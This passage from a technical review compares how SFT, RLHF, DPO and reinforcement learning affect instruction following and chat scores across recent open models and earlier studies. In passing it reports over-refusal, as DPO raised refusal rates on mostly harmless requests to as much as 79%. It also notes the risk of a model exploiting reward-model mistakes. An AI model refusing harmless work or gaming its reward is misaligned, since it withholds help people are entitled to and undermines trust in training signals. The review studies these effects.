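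| Apertus 70B, verifiable rewards | Programs | MMLU-Pro −1.9 | MATH +7.8 | IFEval +7.3 | AlpacaEval +3.3 |
| Apertus 70B, DPO | AI judge | MMLU-Pro +12.5 | MATH +7.0 | IFEval −1.0 | AlpacaEval +33.5 |
| Rufus-Air, reasoning | Programs | GPQA +5.3 | AIME 2025 −2.8 | – | – |
| Rufus-Air, instruction following | Programs and AI judge | GPQA +3.2 | AIME 2025 −1.2 | IFBench +14.0 | – |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF | Existing reward model | – | AIME 2025 0.0 | IFBench +0.7 | Arena-Hard v2: +6.0 on hard prompts, +14.4 on creative writing |
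| Llama-Nemotron Super, RLHF | Existing reward model | Rose | Rose | IFEval fell | Arena-Hard +19.0 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. MATH and AIME are sets of competition math problems. Like IFEval, IFBench uses constraints that a program can check, but it covers 58 newer types. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates decided by an AI judge.

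In both Apertus models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised IFEval scores more than AlpacaEval scores, while DPO raised AlpacaEval scores more. Rufus-Air shows a similar pattern, with its instruction-following stage corresponding to RLVR and its RLHF stage to DPO.

### DPO in Apertus 1.5

AI models supplied all the preferences for Apertus. The developers took about 246,000 prompts from a public dataset and discarded its original responses and labels. The prompts covered chat, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. For the 70B model, a pool of 24 other models wrote new responses, and an AI judge scored them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair for standard DPO training.

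Both models also went through online DPO. The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, a smaller AI judge scores them only for helpfulness, and the model learns to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. The 8B model went through only this version of DPO.

Four of the 37 benchmarks depend on an AI judge's preferences: AlpacaEval, two versions of Arena-Hard, and a test of how well responses fit the published principles. During the DPO stage, scores on these four rose by an average of 12.1 points for the 8B model and 24.8 for the 70B model. Scores on the other 33 rose by an average of 4.7 and 3.5 points. The gains were therefore concentrated in chat, but some other skills also improved. For example, scores for calling software tools correctly rose by about 13 points at both sizes.

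Xu and colleagues also held out six benchmarks, none of which measures chat, and didn't look at them when choosing between checkpoints. DPO raised the average score on these by 2.4 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B model. Both gains were less than half of those on the main set. Most of the 8B model's gain came from AGIEval, where its score rose by 10 points.

The rise of 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro is harder to explain, because training on comparisons between responses shouldn't teach a model many new facts. The model may have made better use of what it already knew. On MMLU-Pro, it can write out its reasoning before answering, and the 70B model's average chat response grew from 253 to 495 tokens over the DPO stage. The share of degenerate outputs also fell, from 10.6% to 3.3%.

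Fixed-answer tasks moved in both directions:

| Task | 8B: SFT | 8B: + RL | 8B: + DPO | 70B: SFT | 70B: + RL | 70B: + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI: does one sentence follow from another? (15 languages) | 45.8 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 42.4 |
| ToxiGen: is a statement hateful? | 53.8 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| SQuADv2: answer a question from a passage | 10.1 | 13.5 | 30.8 | 10.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 |
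| DROP: compare or count things in a passage | 53.2 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 60.6 |

Whether a task has a fixed answer doesn't predict whether DPO will raise or lower its score. XNLI and ToxiGen are both classification tasks with the same scoring method, but DPO lowered the XNLI score and raised the ToxiGen score at both model sizes. The preference data included safety prompts, which may have helped the models classify hateful statements but would have done little to help them judge whether one sentence follows from another. On SQuADv2, DPO more than doubled the 8B model's score and cut the 70B model's by two fifths.

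The gains on constraints may be smaller because the AI judges are worse at judging them. The developers tested their judges on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the best response to a prompt. When scoring helpfulness, the large judge chose correctly 94.7% of the time on safety and 80.4% on factual accuracy, but only 43.1% on precise instruction following. When they told it to score instruction following instead, its accuracy on those prompts fell slightly, to 40.6%. If the judge often misses a broken word limit, DPO will sometimes reward the response that broke it.

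DPO also made both models much more likely to refuse. On a set of requests that sound harmful but mostly aren't, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0%, and the 70B model's from 24.7% to 67.6%. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so the increases are more informative than the rates themselves. Refusing a harmless request is a failure to follow an instruction, and neither IFEval nor AlpacaEval is designed to measure it.

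### RLHF as the last stage of Rufus-Air

Rufus-Air was already good at following constraints before any reinforcement learning, scoring 88.3% on IFEval and 57.8% on IFBench after SFT. GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's developers tuned from the same base with both SFT and reinforcement learning, scored 83.0% and 33.6%. Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds capabilities that later stages mostly refine.

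But SFT in 2026 differs from the SFT in InstructGPT. Amazon used 9 million examples, about 700 times as many as OpenAI. Many of the responses came from other language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models, which had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. A model that imitates their answers can pick up habits they learned from reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Some of what looks like SFT's contribution may therefore come indirectly from RLHF.

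The instruction-following stage came fourth. It used programs to check what they could and an AI judge for the rest. During this stage, the IFEval score rose from 90.5% to 94.5% and the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%. The score on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether a model keeps following earlier instructions in long conversations, rose from 31.1% to 55.8%.

RLHF came last, after three stages on using software tools and searching the web. Amazon collected no new preferences. It used Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model that another company had trained on a mix of human and AI judgments. The developers put this stage at the end to give the model less time to exploit the reward model's mistakes. These are the scores from before and after:

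| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | +6.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | +14.4 |
| IFBench | 80.0% | 80.7% | +0.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0% | 83.8% | −1.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.0 |

The changes on IFBench and AIME are too small to mean anything. Chang and colleagues measured the finished model's IFBench score at 80.7% in this comparison but 76.9% in their main results, so test settings alone can change the score by almost four points.

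RLHF multiplied the model's odds of winning by nearly the same amount on both kinds of task, about 1.7 on hard prompts (from 4.9 to 1 up to 8.1 to 1) and about 1.8 on creative writing (from 0.63 to 1 up to 1.13 to 1). In percentage points, creative writing seems to have gained more than twice as much, which would fit the idea that preference tuning mainly helps with open-ended writing. But much of that difference comes from measuring in percentage points, because a model that already wins 83% of its comparisons on hard prompts has little room to improve.

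Rufus-Air reached 83.1% with no preference tuning of its own, while the fully tuned GLM-4.5-Air scored 55.0% on the same prompts. On creative writing, GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.3% and stayed ahead of Rufus-Air even after Rufus-Air went through RLHF. A model evidently doesn't need a preference-tuning stage to answer difficult questions well, though creative writing may benefit more from one.

The results also depended on the prompts. Amazon considered three public datasets and used only their prompts for training, since the reward model scored whatever Rufus-Air wrote in reply. In two trials, instruction following got worse:

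- On HelpSteer3, a set of varied and fairly complex requests, the reward rose slowly while instruction following and scientific reasoning declined.
- On the unfiltered HH-RLHF dataset, which consists of shorter conversations, instruction following and coding declined noticeably.

The developers then removed HH-RLHF examples with missing, empty or otherwise defective responses, leaving 75,815 of 112,052, and trained the released model on the remaining prompts. They don't give figures for either decline. They also found that prompts with complex constraints didn't suit this stage, because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether a response met the constraints. The near-zero change on IFBench is therefore partly a result of good filtering, since the same method and reward model would have lowered the score with worse prompts.

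HelpSteer3 had looked like the most promising dataset because the reward model scored its preferred responses an average of 6.7 points above its rejected ones, compared with 4.2 points for HH-RLHF. But a reward model can do well on answers written by people or other models and still give poor guidance on the answers Rufus-Air produces during training.

### The trade-off in Llama-Nemotron

NVIDIA's models show a direct conflict between constraints and chat. The Super model began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions and which scored 92.1% on IFEval. NVIDIA compressed it and then taught it to reason using SFT on long worked solutions, after which its score was about 82%. NVIDIA then tried to recover the loss with a short round of reinforcement learning, fewer than 120 steps, in which a program scored the responses.

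RLHF followed, using a reward model that NVIDIA had trained on human ratings. This is the closest any of the recent recipes comes to using human feedback. The Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1. Scores on all the developers' other benchmarks except IFEval also rose, including those for mathematics and science. The developers speculate that RLHF helped the model use knowledge it already had, since neither the prompts nor the reward model focused on mathematics or science.

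Bercovich and colleagues found that training for either IFEval or Arena-Hard tended to lower the score on the other. For Super, they merged models and chose a version that balanced the two scores. The released model scored 89.2% on IFEval, still 3 points below the Llama model it came from.

Preference tuning can also target constraints directly. Nano, NVIDIA's 8B model, had two rounds of a method related to DPO, the second aimed at instruction following. Its IFEval score rose from 69.9% after SFT to 82.1% after both rounds when it answered without first reasoning at length. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell slightly over the same rounds, from 38.0% to 36.6%.

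*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, gives an even clearer exception to the chat pattern. SFT barely changed the model's MMLU-Pro score (50.7%, against 50.4% before) and raised its score on the 2026 AIME from 47% to 53%. The next stage, a form of preference tuning called APO, raised MMLU-Pro to 57.3% and AIME to 70%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the AIME gain from APO is about five problems. Still, APO raised both scores more than SFT did. If the preferred response in a pair is usually the correct one, preference tuning teaches a model to solve problems as well as to please a reader.

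### Earlier studies

Older experiments used smaller models and often more human feedback, and their results vary just as much. AlpacaFarm, the source of the LLaMA-7B figures cited earlier, included runs trained on human preferences. But it reports a single score for all its instructions, so it can't show which tasks improved.

FLASK, a 2023 evaluation that scores skills separately, found that adding RLHF to Vicuna, an early open chat model, improved its logical thinking but lowered its other skills. The researchers blamed the quality of the preference data. That would fit Amazon's results, where the choice of prompts determined whether instruction following declined.

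In their 2024 study *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the preference data from that of the training algorithm. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, improved results by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. So the preference data mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning, at least in those tests.

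Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with RLHF performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, and that the advantage grew as the inputs became more different. However, the RLHF models' responses were much less varied. This hardly matters when a question has one right answer, but someone who asks for twenty story ideas may notice it.

The 2024 study *Does RLHF Scale?* found that larger language models gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. In the Apertus results, the larger model gained more. AlpacaEval rose by 33.5 points for the 70B model and 12.1 for the 8B model. But only the 70B model had the additional round of ordinary DPO, so size isn't the only difference between them.

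### How the order of stages changes the result

Some of a stage's gains may just repair damage from earlier stages. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is an extreme case. The Apertus 8B model scored 50.8% after SFT, 27.6% after reinforcement learning and 75.5% after DPO. An earlier SFT checkpoint of the same model had scored 74.5%, so DPO almost certainly restored access to knowledge the model already had.

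Single benchmarks distort the averages. Xu and colleagues report that preference tuning raised the 8B model's knowledge scores by 13.0 points on average, but the rise is about 6 points without CommonsenseQA. Most of the 70B model's 8.7-point gain in cultural knowledge comes from one test, on which its score fell by 20 points during reinforcement learning and then recovered.

The same report makes it possible to estimate how much two stages overlap. In a side experiment, the developers applied online DPO to an earlier 8B checkpoint straight after SFT, with no reinforcement learning in between. That checkpoint's starting scores were within about 2 points of those in the main series. The gains over SFT were:

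| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | +5.6 | +9.0 | +0.6 |
| Online DPO only | +5.7 | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | +9.4 | +10.5 | +12.7 |

Multi-IF tests whether models follow constraints over several turns and in eight languages. Each kind of training raised the score by 8 or 9 points on its own, but the two together raised it by only 10.5. DPO contributes 7.9 points in the side experiment, where it was used without the other stage, but appears to contribute only 1.5 in the main series, where it came second. Both figures are correct, but neither is DPO's true share, because the two stages fix many of the same mistakes.

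The effects of the two stages overlap much less on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did almost nothing. The link between preference tuning and chat scores is therefore more robust than the finding that preference tuning does little for constraints. The link holds whichever stage comes first, but the finding about constraints depends on the model having already learned to meet them in some other way.

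Further trials support this. When the developers applied online DPO to the SFT version of the older Apertus 1.0 70B, its average constraint score rose from 68.9% to 79.7%, slightly more than its chat score, which rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. An AI judge that is poor at checking precise instructions can still help at this stage. After SFT alone, a model probably makes many obvious mistakes, such as ignoring half of a request, that even a weak judge can detect. Once reinforcement learning has removed those, the remaining mistakes may be too subtle for the judge to catch.

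The same run had serious costs. The coding score fell from 60.5% to 44.3%, and the average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens. Gentler settings avoided the damage to coding but raised the constraint score by only 7 or 8 points. The strength of training mattered in the Apertus 1.0 8B model as well, this time with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of responses:

| Apertus 1.0 8B | IFEval | Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | AlpacaEval |
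|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.1 | 54.1 | 5.1 |
| DPO, settings with the best overall average | 64.1 | 53.6 | 30.2 |
| DPO, settings with the best AlpacaEval score | 58.4 | 32.5 | 44.1 |

Both runs started from the same model. With one group of settings, DPO improved constraint-following, as measured by IFEval, and barely changed the reasoning score. With the other, it added another 14 points on AlpacaEval but lost the IFEval gain and cut the reasoning score by two fifths. A developer who chose settings by chat score alone would pick the second group and conclude that preference tuning harms everything except chat. Some of the extra AlpacaEval points may also reflect style or a judge's bias toward longer answers, although the benchmark is designed to correct for length.

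Later stages can benefit from earlier ones. Chang and colleagues found that instruction-following training worked better on a model already trained to reason than on the SFT model, especially for the most complex requests. The SFT model with the highest scores isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Bercovich and colleagues started reinforcement learning for Ultra, their largest model, from an earlier, lower-scoring SFT checkpoint because it led to a better final model.

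A single sequence of stages can't separate these influences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a better design, with five versions of each model: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. That study is about the values a model expresses, but the same design would work for instruction following. SFT still comes first in all five versions, because the model must learn to answer with an option number before the other stages can use its replies.

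The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, come closer to testing what happens without SFT. The standard version of Olmo 3 goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the developers also trained a version by reinforcement learning directly from the base model (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The standard version's roughly 260,000 preference pairs include some that a GPT model judged, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a final stage of training with verifiable rewards improved the previous generation's scores at both of the sizes tested. But these rewards came from programs, and none of the recent recipes applies preference tuning to a base model that has had no SFT, so they can't show how well a model would follow instructions if it learned from preferences alone.

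## Instruction following obtained without human preference data

Since 2023, researchers have built many models that never learned from human preferences, some with very little training beyond the base model. These models can usually answer ordinary requests, which is evidence against RLHF being the main source of instruction following. They do worse in longer conversations, and some do much worse on explicit constraints. However, the models they were compared with often had more SFT as well as RLHF, so the missing RLHF may not be the reason.

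### A thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65B version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote 200 more examples themselves and adapted 50 from a dataset of language tasks.

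Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. A small amount of SFT was therefore enough to make LIMA competitive with a model trained with RLHF. This comparison doesn't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA, because text-davinci-003 started from a different base model.

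The test may also have favored LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of the test prompts had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. When they checked responses to 50 prompts by hand, LIMA had met the requirements of 44, but 43 of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format. LIMA failed 4 of 20 prompts that had no such example.

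LIMA was weakest in conversation, where it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges in 6 of 10 tests. Adding 30 example conversations to the supervised fine-tuning data reduced failures from 15 of 42 responses to 1 of 46. LIMA also gave unsafe responses to 6 of 30 sensitive prompts, usually when the harmful intent was implicit.

LIMA used no reward model and no comparisons of its model's own responses, but human preferences helped select its training data. From Stack Exchange, LIMA took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10 from readers' votes. Its Reddit examples came from highly upvoted posts. Votes helped select 550 of the 1,000 training examples.

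### Examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the base model untrained. Their method, URIAL, puts the same text in front of every request. It consists of general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three questions with carefully written answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. OpenAI's models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. These are the averages:

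| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

For Llama 2 70B, about two fifths of the improvement over the simple prompt came from the safety rating, which rose from 1.50 to 4.96. Helpfulness rose from 3.70 to 4.72, above the tuned version's 4.50. Lin and colleagues still recommend training for programming, mathematics and agents that carry out tasks.

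Lin and colleagues also looked at what tuning had changed. They had the tuned Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the request and the preceding tokens. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that set the tone or structure, such as "However" and "Remember". The researchers conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant, using knowledge it already had.

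A small share of tokens can still matter a lot. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens. When a user asks for a bear story of no more than two paragraphs, a single token after the second paragraph determines whether the story ends there. The base model's task was also easier than writing an answer alone, because the tuned model had already written the text before each token.

Later tests were less favorable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

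| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's success with Llama 2 70B didn't carry over to stronger models. It performed worst on follow-up questions, partly because its examples each contain only one question and answer. Extending those examples to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more single-exchange examples stopped helping after 10 to 30 examples.

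Some of URIAL's apparent benefit came from how Lin and colleagues generated text. They had the model always choose the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

The tuned models had also been through SFT, so the remaining gap does not measure RLHF's contribution. Zhao and colleagues trained the Mistral base model on 4,000 single-exchange examples without preference tuning and nearly closed the gap, even on follow-up questions.

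### Instruction following as a side effect of other training

A base model can start to follow instructions even when its training data contains none. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7B base models on LIMA's responses with the prompts deleted. They also trained separate copies, each on a single kind of task, such as writing poems. An AI judge compared each of these models with the same base model tuned on both LIMA's prompts and its responses. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

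| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without the prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The base models could apparently already match responses to instructions. For instructions from another dataset, the researchers compared the probability Llama 2 7B assigned to the correct response with the probability it assigned to a response written for a different instruction. The base model gave the correct response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. A base model can rank the correct response above the wrong one and still generate neither, because some other continuation is more probable than both.

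Hewitt and colleagues then tried to produce the same change without training. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token by a weight from hand-written rules:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens, and the third makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The rules add points to a token's score or subtract them. Adding 4 points makes a token about 55 times as likely relative to one whose score hasn't changed.

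With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best model trained on a single task. Without the rule about ending the response, it won only 10.4%. The success of these few rules is better evidence that the change is simple than Lin and colleagues' count of tokens. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change.

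The standard for success in these experiments was low. The researchers regard a win rate above roughly 10% against a 7B model tuned on about 1,000 examples as a sign of reasonable responses. The model trained on math problems also picked up an unwanted tendency to end unrelated answers with four hash marks and a number, the format of its training solutions. But the poems and the three simple rules contain no information about which of two answers a person would prefer, so RLHF can't be necessary for a model to start answering requests. It may still be important for answering them well.

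### The view that tuning mainly teaches style

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. LIMA and URIAL popularized the idea, but later work suggests it is only partly right.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with one trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. Task-specific training gave far better results on grade-school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. But when GPT-4o compared the models' mathematics responses, it chose the LIMA-trained model's more often, even though many of them were wrong. A high win rate for a lightly tuned model therefore doesn't show that it has only style left to learn.

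*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use the language model, so a short program means that little information has to be added to the model to reach that score. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, strong performance was possible with a base model but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (all the training that follows the base stage), less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, pretraining supplies most of the ability, and post-training makes it far easier to use.

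Tuning can also change how a model processes text. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that models kept their internal representation of a text after post-training but often became worse at using that representation to answer a question. The change involved weights in the early layers, so it affected more than the output's format. In some models, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the model answers.

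These findings cover post-training as a whole and don't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. If tuning teaches more than style, much of what it teaches beyond style could come from SFT.

### Stronger demonstrations in place of AI feedback

Many open models go through SFT and then learn from an AI judge's preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the gain from the second stage arises because the demonstrations in the first are weak. The popular SFT dataset ShareGPT contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preferences usually came from GPT-4, a stronger model. A model trained this way learns from GPT-4 only in the second stage, which may make preference tuning look more valuable than it is.

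The researchers tested this on several base models, using the same set of prompts throughout:

- **SFT on GPT-3.5 answers:** the model imitated GPT-3.5 on all the prompts.
- **SFT on GPT-3.5 answers, then GPT-4 feedback:** the model imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts. On the rest, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and the researchers trained the model with DPO.
- **SFT on GPT-4 answers:** the model imitated GPT-4 on all the prompts, with no feedback stage.

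Adding GPT-4 feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5 answers raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than 10 points for most base models, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4 answers alone did at least as well as this two-stage training for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results were much the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

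The test should have favored the feedback version, because the same AI model supplied the training preferences and judged the final responses, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the models being trained rarely produced answers as good as GPT-4's. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from comparisons of the student's own answers, because hardly any of those were good enough to reinforce.

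The researchers warn against applying this result to human feedback. GPT-4 can write a good answer as easily as it can judge one, but people find judging answers much easier than writing them. The demonstrations in the InstructGPT study were also short, which left a lot of room for preference data to improve the model.

### Checklists and programs as rewards

A checklist states the criteria that a simple preference leaves out. In the 2025 paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model turn each instruction into a list of questions. For the bear story, the questions might be whether the bear befriends a seal, whether it returns home and whether the story has at most two paragraphs. An AI judge scored responses on each question, with help from a program where possible. The researchers used the combined scores to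 pair better responses with worse ones, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

Training with checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested, which no other method in the comparison did. Scores rose by 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test detailed instructions, and by 3 points on Arena-Hard. The method needed no new human preferences, but the starting model had already been through preference tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that checklists can replace RLHF from the beginning.

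Training on constraints that a program can check doesn't require even an AI judge, but a model may learn to follow only the constraints it practiced. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and developers often train on similar ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses newer types, to test for this problem. It also introduced 29 further types for training.

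Models with high IFEval scores often did poorly on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, trained with SFT and DPO, scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. After reinforcement learning on a wide range of constraints, it scored 92.2% and 45.9%. The training carried over to constraints not used in training, but the model still failed more than half of them. Newer models have scored higher on IFBench, such as Amazon's Rufus-Air, which reached about 80% in 2026.

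Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models this way, without SFT or preference tuning first. These models did nearly as well on IFEval as those that started from a tuned version, and generally better on IFBench. Models can therefore learn to follow explicit constraints without human preference data. But models trained only on constraints tended to prioritize the constraints over the rest of the request, and their general responses got worse. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a score from a preference-trained reward model to counter this.

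### Reinforcement learning toward reference answers

Reinforcement learning can also improve open-ended responses without preference judgments from humans or AI. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with supervised reward, uses ordinary SFT data, in which each prompt comes with a reference response. The model writes eight responses to each prompt and gets a higher reward for those closer in meaning to the reference.

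A separate embedding model measures the closeness. It turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

$$r(x,y,y^*)=\frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the model's response, y* the reference, and E(y) the list of numbers for y. The similarity between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, while the similarity between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The researchers also subtracted a point for long repeated passages.

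Three base models were trained on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Tülu and Infinity. The table gives results with the smaller of two embedding models. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for response length.

| Base model and data | AlpacaEval: SFT | AlpacaEval: RLSR | AlpacaEval: SFT, then RLSR | IFEval: base | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 58.4 | 20.6 |
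| Llama 3.1 8B, Infinity | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 46.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tülu | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Infinity | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 42.0 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Tülu | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Infinity | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 64.3 | 67.2 |

RLSR alone beat SFT on AlpacaEval in four of the six cases, and SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT in all six. The length correction affects some of these differences. Without it, the win rates for Qwen2.5 7B on Infinity were 19.6% for SFT and 22.6% for both RLSR alone and the combination, so the combination no longer had an advantage over RLSR alone.

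RLSR largely failed to teach Llama to follow explicit constraints. It greatly improved the base model's responses to open-ended requests, raising its AlpacaEval win rate from only 0.2%, but its IFEval score barely changed. A likely reason is that a response can have nearly the same meaning as the reference and still break a rule about commas or capital letters. RLSR was more useful after SFT. With the Tülu data, adding it raised all three models' IFEval scores by 4 to 10 points.

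On the 18 standard benchmarks, which include IFEval but are mostly fixed-answer tasks, RLSR alone usually did better than SFT, winning on 9 to 16 of them depending on the model and data. It also beat the combination slightly more often than not, in 64 of the 108 comparisons across the six cases.

Much of RLSR's advantage on these tests comes from SFT lowering the models' scores. With the Tülu data, SFT cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 33.0 to 23.1, while RLSR left it at 32.7. However, Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times as high for SFT as for RLSR with Llama, and 10 times as high with Qwen. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and SFT with a lower rate might have done less harm, as it did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

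RLSR weakens the case that human preferences account for all of RLHF's effects. SFT and RLSR used the same prompts and reference responses, so the AlpacaEval gains came from training the model on its own responses, using an embedding model and considerably more computation, rather than from new human judgments. Lambert suggests that RLHF generalizes well because it scores whole responses and shows the model what to avoid. RLSR also scores whole responses and can make low-scoring ones less likely, without using preferences.

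The RLSR results show that reinforcement learning can improve on SFT without preference data. But the researchers didn't compare RLSR with RLHF, so a reward model trained on human preferences might have produced much larger gains in the same setup.

### Human feedback at second hand

Many of these methods may still depend on RLHF indirectly, as Rufus-Air's SFT may have done. Sharma and colleagues' best SFT models imitated GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Lin and colleagues modeled URIAL's example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and suggest that those models' tendency to use lists came from human feedback. Zhao and colleagues' 4,000 examples came from GPT-4 Turbo. Both datasets used for RLSR include many responses from models of this kind. The AI judges had also learned from human preferences, so they may favor responses that resemble their own.

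OpenAI has already paid to collect human preferences for GPT-4, so results from models trained on GPT-4's answers aren't good evidence that human preferences are unimportant. Training on those answers saves developers the cost of collecting preferences themselves, and the resulting model doesn't necessarily need RLHF of its own.

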